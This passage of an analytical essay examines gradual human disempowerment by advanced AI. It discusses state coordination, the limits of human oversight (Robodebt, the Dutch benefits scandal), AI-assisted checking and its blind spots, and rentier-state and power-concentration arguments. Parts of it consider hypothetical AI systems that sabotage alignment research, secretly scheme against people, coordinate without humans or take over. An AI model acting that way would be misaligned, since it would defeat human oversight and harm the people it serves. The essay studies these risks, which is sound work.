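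Davidson also sketched a scenario in which coordination fails, and found it more convincing than expected. There might be about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of executives and officials, each with some say. They wouldn't expect to die from losing control, so their selfish reasons to prevent it would be fairly weak. Some would refuse to deal with an enemy even when both sides stood to gain, as in several present-day wars. Davidson still expects power to be more concentrated than this, which would make agreement easier.

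A commenter on the essay points out that cooperation produces gains the parties can then fight over. In the payoff table, two governments that keep human approval together save 4 compared with both handing over. An even split seems obvious there because the governments are identical. If one had the better AI, it could demand a larger share in return for keeping human approval, and there is no rule for deciding what share would be right.

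### Whether smarter advisers make agreements easier

AI might help with both bargaining and verification. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, describes an AI that rival states could all inspect before trusting it to enforce an agreement between them. Human governments have never had such an enforcer. Duvenaud supports developing such tools and also sees a more modest use for AI forecasts. If everyone already consulted the same models and regarded them as neutral, a politician could cite their warnings to justify an agreement that required sacrifices.

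Rivals would find it difficult to inspect each other's AIs. Davidson imagines one country's AI asking to examine all the code and training data of a second country's AI, to check that the second AI will keep its promises. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might send its secrets home. To rule that out, it would first have to inspect the first country's AI, and the first country would have the same reason to refuse. A jointly built AI might avoid the problem, but the two countries would have to trust each other enough to build it.

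In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud asks whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose several states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat at least as capable as a person. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a demand. If an agreement between two states would save 4 units in total and one diplomat irrevocably demands 3, the other does better to accept the remaining 1 than to get nothing. But if both demand 3 before learning of the other's demand, the total exceeds 4 and there is no deal. Better diplomats would foresee this danger, but they would also see the advantage of committing early. States with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated agreement for fear that they would eventually lose their power because of it.

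Duvenaud isn't certain of this, and accepts that an AI truly aligned with one person might find a way to keep that person out of such traps. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but otherwise they might enter a trap knowing exactly what it is.

Duvenaud expects the most powerful people to get better AI first and to use it mostly for their own interests, because their competitors will. Duvenaud thinks the results could be very good if everyone instead received a much better AI on the same day, asked it what to do for the good of humanity, and did it. AI systems can use coordination tools more easily than people can, so these tools could help AI systems act together without human involvement. Duvenaud expects the world's ability to coordinate to grow while human influence shrinks, and doesn't know whether people will still have enough influence to shape agreements by the time they become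 possible.

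## Whether people can oversee decisions they no longer make

Governments that hand decisions to AI usually still have someone check them. The second premise is that this check weakens, and researchers have described several ways this could happen. Overseers may accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias) or follow it only when it confirms a prejudice (selective adherence). They can also lose the skill to notice mistakes, even if they are willing to look for them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that even a skilled and well-meaning overseer is useless without the power to change the outcome. In real governments, the lack of that power has mattered at least as much as psychology.

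### Officials who receive advice from an algorithm

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, which contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of its source.

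The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but alertness caused by a disaster might fade. The experiments also compare an algorithm with a human adviser, so they can't rule out that people defer too much to both. Nor were the participants under pressure to finish a day's caseload.

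The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Italy and Germany who make similar decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game and added up numbers against the clock, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how the applicants they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

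Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Bankers with the generic AI got back about 110 points on a loan of 100. Bankers without any AI got 109, which was no better than choosing at random. Always following the generic AI's advice would have returned 120, though that figure may be too high because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the AI.

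The generic AI also made the professionals choose fewer Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. The full report finds that the AI weakened an existing preference for female applicants. The conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, instead reports that the AI turned this preference into discrimination against women. Either way, having a person make the final choice did not remove the AI's bias.

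Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two experiments therefore lend little support to the familiar picture of an official who approves whatever the computer proposes. They suggest instead that people override the AI often enough but at the wrong times. An employer would struggle to find this out by asking, because professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

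People sometimes override a machine when they should. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and operators who stepped in when a self-driving car was heading into danger. Both groups had information besides the machine's recommendation, such as what they knew about the family or could see on the road. In the article's own experiment, by contrast, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

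### Why a better AI is harder to check

Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share p of them right. A reviewer corrects a share h of its mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − p)h > pf, or h/f > p/(1 − p)

A fairly good reviewer might catch half of the mistakes (h = 0.5) and wrongly overturn one correct decision in 50 (f = 0.02), so that h/f is 25. For 10,000 benefit claims, this gives:

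| AI's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors with review | h/f needed for review to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,160 | 4 |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 248 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 205 | 999 |

The reviewer is equally competent in every row, but prevents 840 errors in the first and adds 195 in the last. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports the same pattern in research. Where AI exceeds human expertise, joint decisions may be slightly better than human ones, but human involvement tends to make them less accurate than the AI's alone. An agency that recorded its errors honestly could therefore have a good reason to stop reviewing, even if no one there was lazy or biased.

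The table treats all errors as equally bad, even though they often aren't. If a missed mistake makes a family lose its home and a needless correction only delays a payment, the first might count 100 times as much. With those weights, review would cut the total harm in the last row from 1,000 to about 700. Reviewers also do less damage if they can only send a case back for a second look. These are good reasons to keep people involved where rare mistakes are terrible, but someone has to identify those areas in advance, and reviewers have to keep catching half of the mistakes.

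### Losing a skill and never gaining it

A study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies suggests that skill can decline within months. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies during the three months before an AI tool arrived. The tool was then available only on some days, and on days without it the rate fell to 22.4%. In 1,000 colonoscopies, the doctors would miss growths in 60 patients that they would previously have found. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other changes may explain part of the difference, and one of the researchers says that more studies are needed.

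The same article describes an older case that is closer to the work of a government office. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several of their routine tasks.

The best recent trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), measured learning. In it, 52 software engineers completed a short task with a programming library that was new to them. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers with AI were not significantly faster at the task on average.

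The trial had 52 participants and quizzed them the same day, so it can't show how much skill people lose over a career. But it does isolate the effect of the AI, which the Polish study could not. Shen and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which sells AI assistants, so the result went against their employer's interests. Anthropic points out that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. Engineers who handed the whole task to the assistant learned little, while some who asked for explanations and thought the problem through did about as well as those without AI.

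The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose their skills from novices who never develop them. If a ministry wants to take work back from an AI, experts who have lost some skill can practise again. But if the ministry has recruited no junior analysts for 20 years, it will have nobody to retrain.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Many governments answer worries about algorithms by promising that a human will check the results. The American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). His first objection is that the policies assume people can do this checking, when the evidence suggests that they mostly can't.

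The second, more original objection is that if the check doesn't work, promising one does harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm acceptable to people who would otherwise have opposed it. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can also blame the official who approved it, often a junior one with little time and no say in whether to use the software. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed reviewers can do the job.

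The argument depends on whether agencies would have held back without the promise of review, which Green's survey of policies can't show. Some governments have gone ahead with hardly any review.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt looked for overpaid welfare benefits. Before that, staff compared the income people reported with their tax records, selected about 20,000 suspicious cases a year, and contacted employers where the figures disagreed. The new system compared the records, wrote to claimants and calculated their debts with very little staff involvement. At its peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

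The tax records gave income for a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the year's income by 26. Suppose a student earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 a fortnight, the system bills the student 13 × 200 = 2,600 dollars, though the student owes nothing. To avoid paying, the student had to find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier.

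Several people saw the problem in time. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which kept the question out of higher courts, and it continued to use averages for everyone else. The ombudsman investigated the same year but did not settle whether the method was legal.

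In November 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped relying on averages alone when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

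### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal says that the model used not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials knew an application had scored highly but received no explanation of why.

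Under a rule that people had made, the authority demanded the entire benefit back from parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received 10,000 euros and was a few hundred euros short on its own contribution could owe all 10,000. Many parents fell deep into debt.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, too, some people were in a position to object. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but managers did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman criticised the same group of cases that August. The highest court for benefit disputes upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised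 more than 40,000 parents as victims.

It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Human investigators had picked out many of the families, including those in Palmen's memo, by treating all the clients of a childcare agency as suspects. An official who shared that suspicion would have found the model's scores convincing, as selective adherence would predict. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals after their experiment, most put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who does that is unlikely to resist an agency determined to find fraud.

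### What carries over to a superintelligence

Simple arithmetic produced the Australian debts, and the Dutch model was far less capable than a modern language model. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to confuse annual with fortnightly income. It might well have warned both governments that they were breaking the law and explained to every parent which receipt was missing. Much of what went wrong was human stubbornness, which better AI could reduce if its operators wanted it to.

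The way these governments ignored their critics is still relevant to superintelligent AI. In both countries, somebody understood the mistake years before the government corrected it. Carney could decide only one case at a time, Palmen could only advise, and the claimants knew their own wages but had to challenge a system in which they were presumed wrong. None of them had automation bias, but they lacked the power to stop a scheme that those in charge wanted to continue. A more intelligent system would not have given them that power.

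People may not be able to discover an AI planner's mistakes in the same way. The student knew the debt was false, and anyone with a calculator and the student's payslips could show it. A dementia patient whose care an AI planner has cut may never learn that another budget was possible, and so may never complain to a tribunal. In both countries, lawyers, journalists, judges and members of parliament outside the agency also helped correct the mistakes, and they did not depend on the agency's system for their facts.

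Speed could make matters worse. Robodebt sent out letters about 50 times as fast as staff had selected cases, while the courts worked at their usual pace. The faster such a system works, the more harm it does before a court rules.

### How people supervise AI agents

Some of the best figures on how closely people supervise AI agents come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Users can approve each action or let it proceed without asking. According to a summary of Anthropic's study on the website jc-aiwiki, new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though a typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.

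Other figures complicate this apparent example of the second premise. The newsletter Latent Space notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent almost twice as often. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which may be the better way to supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent failed less, rather than because they were careless.

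Anthropic also thinks that users delegate less to Claude than it could handle. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of a set of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of stretches of work ended within about 42 minutes. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time the agent ran. If users do delegate less than they could, that is mild evidence against the idea that people hand over tasks as soon as a machine can do them.

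These figures exclude the mistakes that users missed. Programmers are also unusually well placed to supervise, because they can run the code and see whether it works, while a minister cannot try out next year's budget before it takes effect. It is also unclear how long programmers' own judgement will stay sharp, given that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to a later Anthropic study.

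People also bring AI assistants their private decisions, where nobody else reviews the result. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud, published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values, for example by sending a partner an AI-written message word for word and regretting it. The study found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in around one in 50 to 70.

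The severe cases are rare, but assistants have many users. If people held 100 million such conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 severe cases daily. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more favourably than ordinary ones, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse. The study measured the potential for harm in what people wrote, mostly without data on what they did afterwards. It also provides little evidence about officials, who have colleagues and procedures to restrain them.

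### Using AI to oversee AI

Sharma and colleagues could not have read 1.5 million conversations themselves, so they had AI models classify them. The best reply to the second premise is that when AI makes decisions too numerous and complex for people to check, other AI systems can likewise do most of the checking. They don't get tired after hundreds of files, and they can search for errors where no government could afford to send a person.

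Some experiments suggest that AI can help people make better judgments even when they know much less than the AI. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for opposing answers, and the judges could see which of their quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The genuine quotations probably mattered a great deal, because judges could trust them whichever debater was lying. Payslips can serve the same purpose in a dispute about a benefit claim, but there is much less evidence of this kind in a dispute about the best budget for the next 20 years.

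The reply works because confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding one. In Robodebt, an AI checker could have reported that a claimant had no job in the fortnights in question, and an official could have confirmed this with one phone call. In the inequality above, the checker raises h, the share of mistakes caught, and the official keeps f low by throwing out false alarms, so together they could meet a standard that neither could meet alone.

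An official who relies on an AI checker can confirm only what it reports. If it flags 30 files out of 10,000, the official can review those 30 to see whether it was right, but has to trust that it missed nothing in the other 9,970. Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because the official would then have to trust the second one.

Officials can test whether a checker that reports no errors is reliable by planting mistakes on purpose, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. If they hide 300 errors among the files and the checker finds all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind (3/300). They don't need to know how the checker works. But they can plant only the kinds of errors they know how to make, and a superintelligence might make other kinds that the test doesn't cover.

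A good checker could shrink that gap by teaching people to recognise new kinds of error, much as some of Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned by asking for explanations. If people still can't tell whether an alleged mistake is real after a careful explanation, AI-assisted oversight leaves them choosing which AI to believe. People could probably judge alleged mistakes in most benefit claims, but probably not in a good deal of long-term economic planning.

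## Whether governments would still serve people they no longer need

A government that could no longer check its AI systems would still have selfish reasons to look after its citizens, because it needs their work, their taxes and their cooperation. The third premise is that AI would remove those reasons. Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for it, which rests on six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
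2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich can lobby for laws that make it richer.
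6. If enough of these systems drift away from what people want, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test. Every society so far has run on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that people therefore easily overlook the protection this gives them. Without a different kind of society for comparison, people can also easily exaggerate that protection.

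### What a state gets from its people

Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their people for money and soldiers. A government that wanted a productive workforce had to pay for schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. On this account, the same dependence led authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

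States also depend on people's willingness to cooperate. Most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, and police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed.

AI could replace much of this. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government could live on taxes from AI profits, and educating its citizens would no longer pay for itself. If machines did the policing and fighting, there would be no soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let a government break up protests before they started. AI might also draft and interpret most of the law. People already need lawyers to deal with a court, and they might then need an AI system just to find out what their rights were.

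An example with invented numbers shows how people's leverage could shrink. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 90 of it from human work, and a general strike would stop a fifth of that 90. The government would give up as much as 0.2 × 90 = 18 to avoid the strike. If AI took over until human work provided only 10 of the 100, the government would give up at most 0.2 × 10 = 2. But if AI also made the economy ten times as large, and people still provided a tenth of the revenue, a strike would threaten 0.2 × 100 = 20. People could then demand slightly more than they could at first, although the strike would threaten only 2% of the budget instead of 18%. Growth can make up for lost leverage for a while, but not once the human contribution gets close to zero.

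History gives two reasons to doubt that being needed matters this much. First, it often hasn't protected people. Weber's remark about slaves applies here, and the Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodians to grow its rice but caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of them in under four years. Second, governments look after many people they don't need. Retired people rarely fight in wars and mostly pay less income tax than when they worked, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care.

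Kulveit and colleagues can answer the first point. They accept that states have done abhorrent things to people they depended on, and claim only that such regimes eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic needs. The Khmer Rouge did fall quickly, though to a Vietnamese invasion. The pensioners are a harder case. Pensioners vote, and so do their working children, who expect to grow old themselves. Whether pensions would survive in a country where nobody worked depends on whether votes would still have influence when voters had no other bargaining power.

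### Comfortable without influence, or destitute

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people live well but lose their influence. Crime and corruption might fall, public services might improve, and elections would continue. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with new art and stronger ties between tribes, but have little influence over the states around them.

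"Absolute disempowerment" means that people can't meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms, however rich the economy is. Suppose a field earns its owner 1,000 dollars a year growing wheat, and a data centre operator offers 20,000 dollars a year for the land. One such deal harms nobody, but thousands could make bread too expensive for people living on a small state payment. The two outcomes are close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement and incapacitation.

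A rich government could feed everybody at very little cost to itself, so something more must happen for people to end up destitute rather than comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen with what they call a shifted burden. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they solve an economic problem by becoming dependent on the government just as it comes to depend less on them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become full-time activists, since persuading the government to give their group more would be the only way to get ahead. They might also have to compete for the money with simulated beings. The resources that keep one person alive could run perhaps millions of these beings, and some voters or officials might come to find them more deserving.

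That last part is speculative and depends on people accepting simulated beings as rivals for public money. The point about the shifted burden is more solid, because a worker who loses a state payment can look for a job, whereas someone in a fully automated economy could only ask the state to reverse its decision.

### Oil states

Some governments already need their people's taxes much less than others do. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on income from oil or another resource. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens.

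The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Michael Ross, who compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Oil also brings in wealth without moving many people into the skilled jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise.

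Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, so comparing one country with another can mislead. A dictatorship may also rely on oil because it has failed to build any other industry, in which case bad government causes the reliance on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that, over the long run, countries did not tend to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became slightly more so.

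In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but not about the years since roughly 1980. Foreign companies used to take most of the profit from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s governments seized much more of it, and afterwards oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

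This suggests that AI's effect would depend on who collects the money. A government that taxes large AI companies at home would resemble an oil state after 1980. But a government whose citizens lose their jobs to a foreign company's AI might lose its old tax revenue and gain little in return.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It saves its oil revenue in a fund and limits spending to roughly the fund's expected return. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still pay high taxes, staff the hospitals and serve in the army, so the state has never been able to do without them.

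Oil states also depend on people's work, but in some of them this has done those people little good. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote. Overall, research moderately supports the idea that easy money helps dictators stay in power, and gives much less support to the idea that it brings down established democracies. AI might have a larger effect than oil, because oil can pay for soldiers and officials but cannot replace them. Evidence from oil states cannot establish how much larger that effect would be.

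### Owners who need no workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario centred on the owners of capital instead of the state, and presents it as a worst case, not a forecast. It starts from an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended voting rights because they feared unrest, which endangered their lives and stopped their factories. Carvalho thinks AI could reduce both dangers, because robots don't strike and surveillance makes revolts easier to prevent. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these helped to quell it.

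The wealthy families in Carvalho's scenario might need nobody else, unlike feudal lords, who needed peasants, stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays workers and buys food and services, and the state taxes each of those transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and used them to clean its house and farm its land, there would be no transactions left to tax. Governments would struggle to pay for pensions and schools, and the owners would have no material reason to help.

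Kulveit and colleagues therefore worry about a state so rich from AI that it can ignore its citizens, while Carvalho worries about one too poor to help them. Kulveit and colleagues seem more likely to be right about countries with large AI companies. A family can use robots to grow its own vegetables but would have trouble making its own computer chips, and Carvalho concedes in a footnote that the new elite might trade critical resources among themselves. Governments could try to tax that trade.

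Another part of Carvalho's argument applies directly to ministries. Suppose an organisation replaces $10 million of wages with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier can raise its price to nearly $10 million, or higher if rehiring would be slow. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho expects it to help a few AI companies absorb other industries, especially if governments exempt them from ordinary regulation on national security grounds. Competition from cheap rival models would weaken this effect, and Carvalho thought the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 had made such competition more likely. But cheap models would not stop owners and workers from losing their mutual dependence, because that can happen without a monopoly.

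Carvalho infers too much from the owners' lack of a reason to be generous. In an economy ten times as large as today's, giving every citizen today's average income would take only a tenth of output. Owners would save little by refusing, so habit, law, conscience and family ties could determine whether they pay. Carvalho replies that elites who live apart from everyone else would gradually lose those ties. That may happen, but it is a claim about culture and doesn't follow from the economics.

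### What the wage figures show so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. This share would be one of the first figures to change if people were no longer needed. In the United States, it is at its lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 53.8% at the end of 2025 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 52.9% in the second quarter, according to GDN Online.

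Most of the fall in the labour share has little to do with AI. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and had fallen by about 11 points before 2026. It has fallen by about one point since. Economists usually attribute the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation. The decline is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who write that the American labour share has stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. They use a different series, but a long decline would support their argument less than they might think, because it shows that workers can lose a large part of their share for reasons unrelated to being replaceable.

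The labour share also measures workers' share of income, which can differ from how much they are needed. A hospital needs its nurses whether it pays them well or badly. A government that waited for wages to fall might also have very little time left to act. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before AI can do everything.

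### Davidson's case for power concentration

If wages did disappear, the money would go to whoever owned the machines. Suppose that owners receive everything workers don't, which is now 47.1% of output. If wages fell to zero and output stayed the same, owners' income would rise by a factor of 100/47.1, or about 2.1. The income of a household that now earns 50,000 dollars in wages and 1,000 from savings would fall to about 2,100 dollars, while that of a household that earns 1 million from shares would rise to about 2.1 million. Output would have to grow 24-fold for the first household to regain its original income.

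In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the case for total disempowerment fails here. Most people could lose their influence, Davidson accepts, but the second household has gained a great deal. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can make more copies until competition drives wages down to the cost of running the hardware, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax any savings they did have. Rich people would still decide what the economy produces and, as customers, which films and ideas succeed. For these reasons, Davidson's guess is ten to one in favour of power concentration if AI is well aligned.

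In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that low AI wages alone would not keep humans safe, just as monkeys would not be safe from human domination merely because humans reproduced until they could barely feed themselves. Davidson answered that nobody designed the human economy to serve monkeys, whereas an AI economy would serve its human owners. That seems right as long as the owners' rights hold.

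Kulveit doubts that governments would keep serving people they no longer need. Shares and tax-funded payments have value only because a state enforces the rules, so people who live on them depend entirely on the state. Kulveit also thinks that people can lose control of money collected in their name. Centuries ago, the British king could spend the taxes collected for him. He no longer can, though the tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Duvenaud made a similar point to Wiblin about the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the vast new wealth it brought.

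The history of the monarchy supports Davidson at least as well as it supports Kulveit. As another commenter pointed out, English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. On that reading, people at the top resist losing power and give it up only under force or the threat of it. The aristocracy is a better example for Kulveit's side, since landowners lost power to cotton mill owners without anyone having to overthrow them. But most of those landowners stayed rich, and what they lost went to other people.

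### Whose orders a government's AI would follow

Kulveit's best argument is that a government's AI systems could be "aligned" in two different ways. They might be aligned with the state as an institution, in which case, Kulveit argues, they could keep the state running while the humans at the top merely approved what they proposed. Or they might be aligned with a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson's few dozen powerful people would keep control only in the second case, and both officials and citizens would have good reason to fight it.

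Davidson asked why leaders in the first case wouldn't see what was coming and change the AI's goals. A state's official goals also include protecting its people, so an AI loyal to the state ought to protect them. Kulveit's argument therefore works only if what a state rewards, such as growth, military strength or its own survival, differs from its official purpose. The two often differ. The Australian welfare department that ran Robodebt officially existed to help people with low incomes, but an AI that learned its goals from the department's conduct in those years would have learned to collect debts.

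Davidson also doubts that moderately misaligned AI would stay that way for long. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment research during the supposed decline. If they were reasonably trustworthy, they would improve the next generation, which would then do still better. Untrustworthy ones might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary takeover. Moderate misalignment does last in Davidson's sketch of a world too divided to coordinate. People there compete by using AI systems that give them a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% to ends no human cares about, and they justify the waste with popular ideologies. Davidson doubts that culture would change that much, partly because older generations would no longer be dying off.

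One of Kulveit's co-authors described a simpler way leaders could knowingly give up control. A leader could accept a bargain that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over. Leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted. No AI would have to deceive anyone, but the leaders would have to care very little about what came after them.

### What shareholders and voters could still stop

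Another critic set out three conditions under which people would keep control. AI systems would have to be honest enough for their makers to prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. Powerful societies would have to withhold strong property rights from AI systems until they were confident the systems were aligned. And the world would have to avoid any war large enough to make destroying humanity look like an acceptable risk. As long as these conditions held, shareholders could see what their companies' AI systems were doing and redirect them, and voters could remove politicians who let people starve. The critic was far from sure of the first condition, putting the chance of AI that secretly schemes against people at perhaps 20%, and agreed that once any condition failed, the feedback between economy, state and culture would make it hard to restore.

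A co-author of the paper largely agreed that the conditions mattered but thought serious disempowerment could happen even if none of them fully broke down. Much harm comes from ruthless but technically honest business practices. AI systems might make most of the decisions about property without ever legally owning it, because checking those decisions would be slow and expensive. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. A chief executive who did notice something harmful might be unable to stop it alone if every competitor was doing the same.

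The critic answered that ignorant shareholders still get paid, like the index fund investor. The critic argued that anyone trying to show that everybody loses has to explain how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, or why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. The paper doesn't explain either. Its co-author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a sudden takeover by AI systems more likely.

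### Seizing a state with AI

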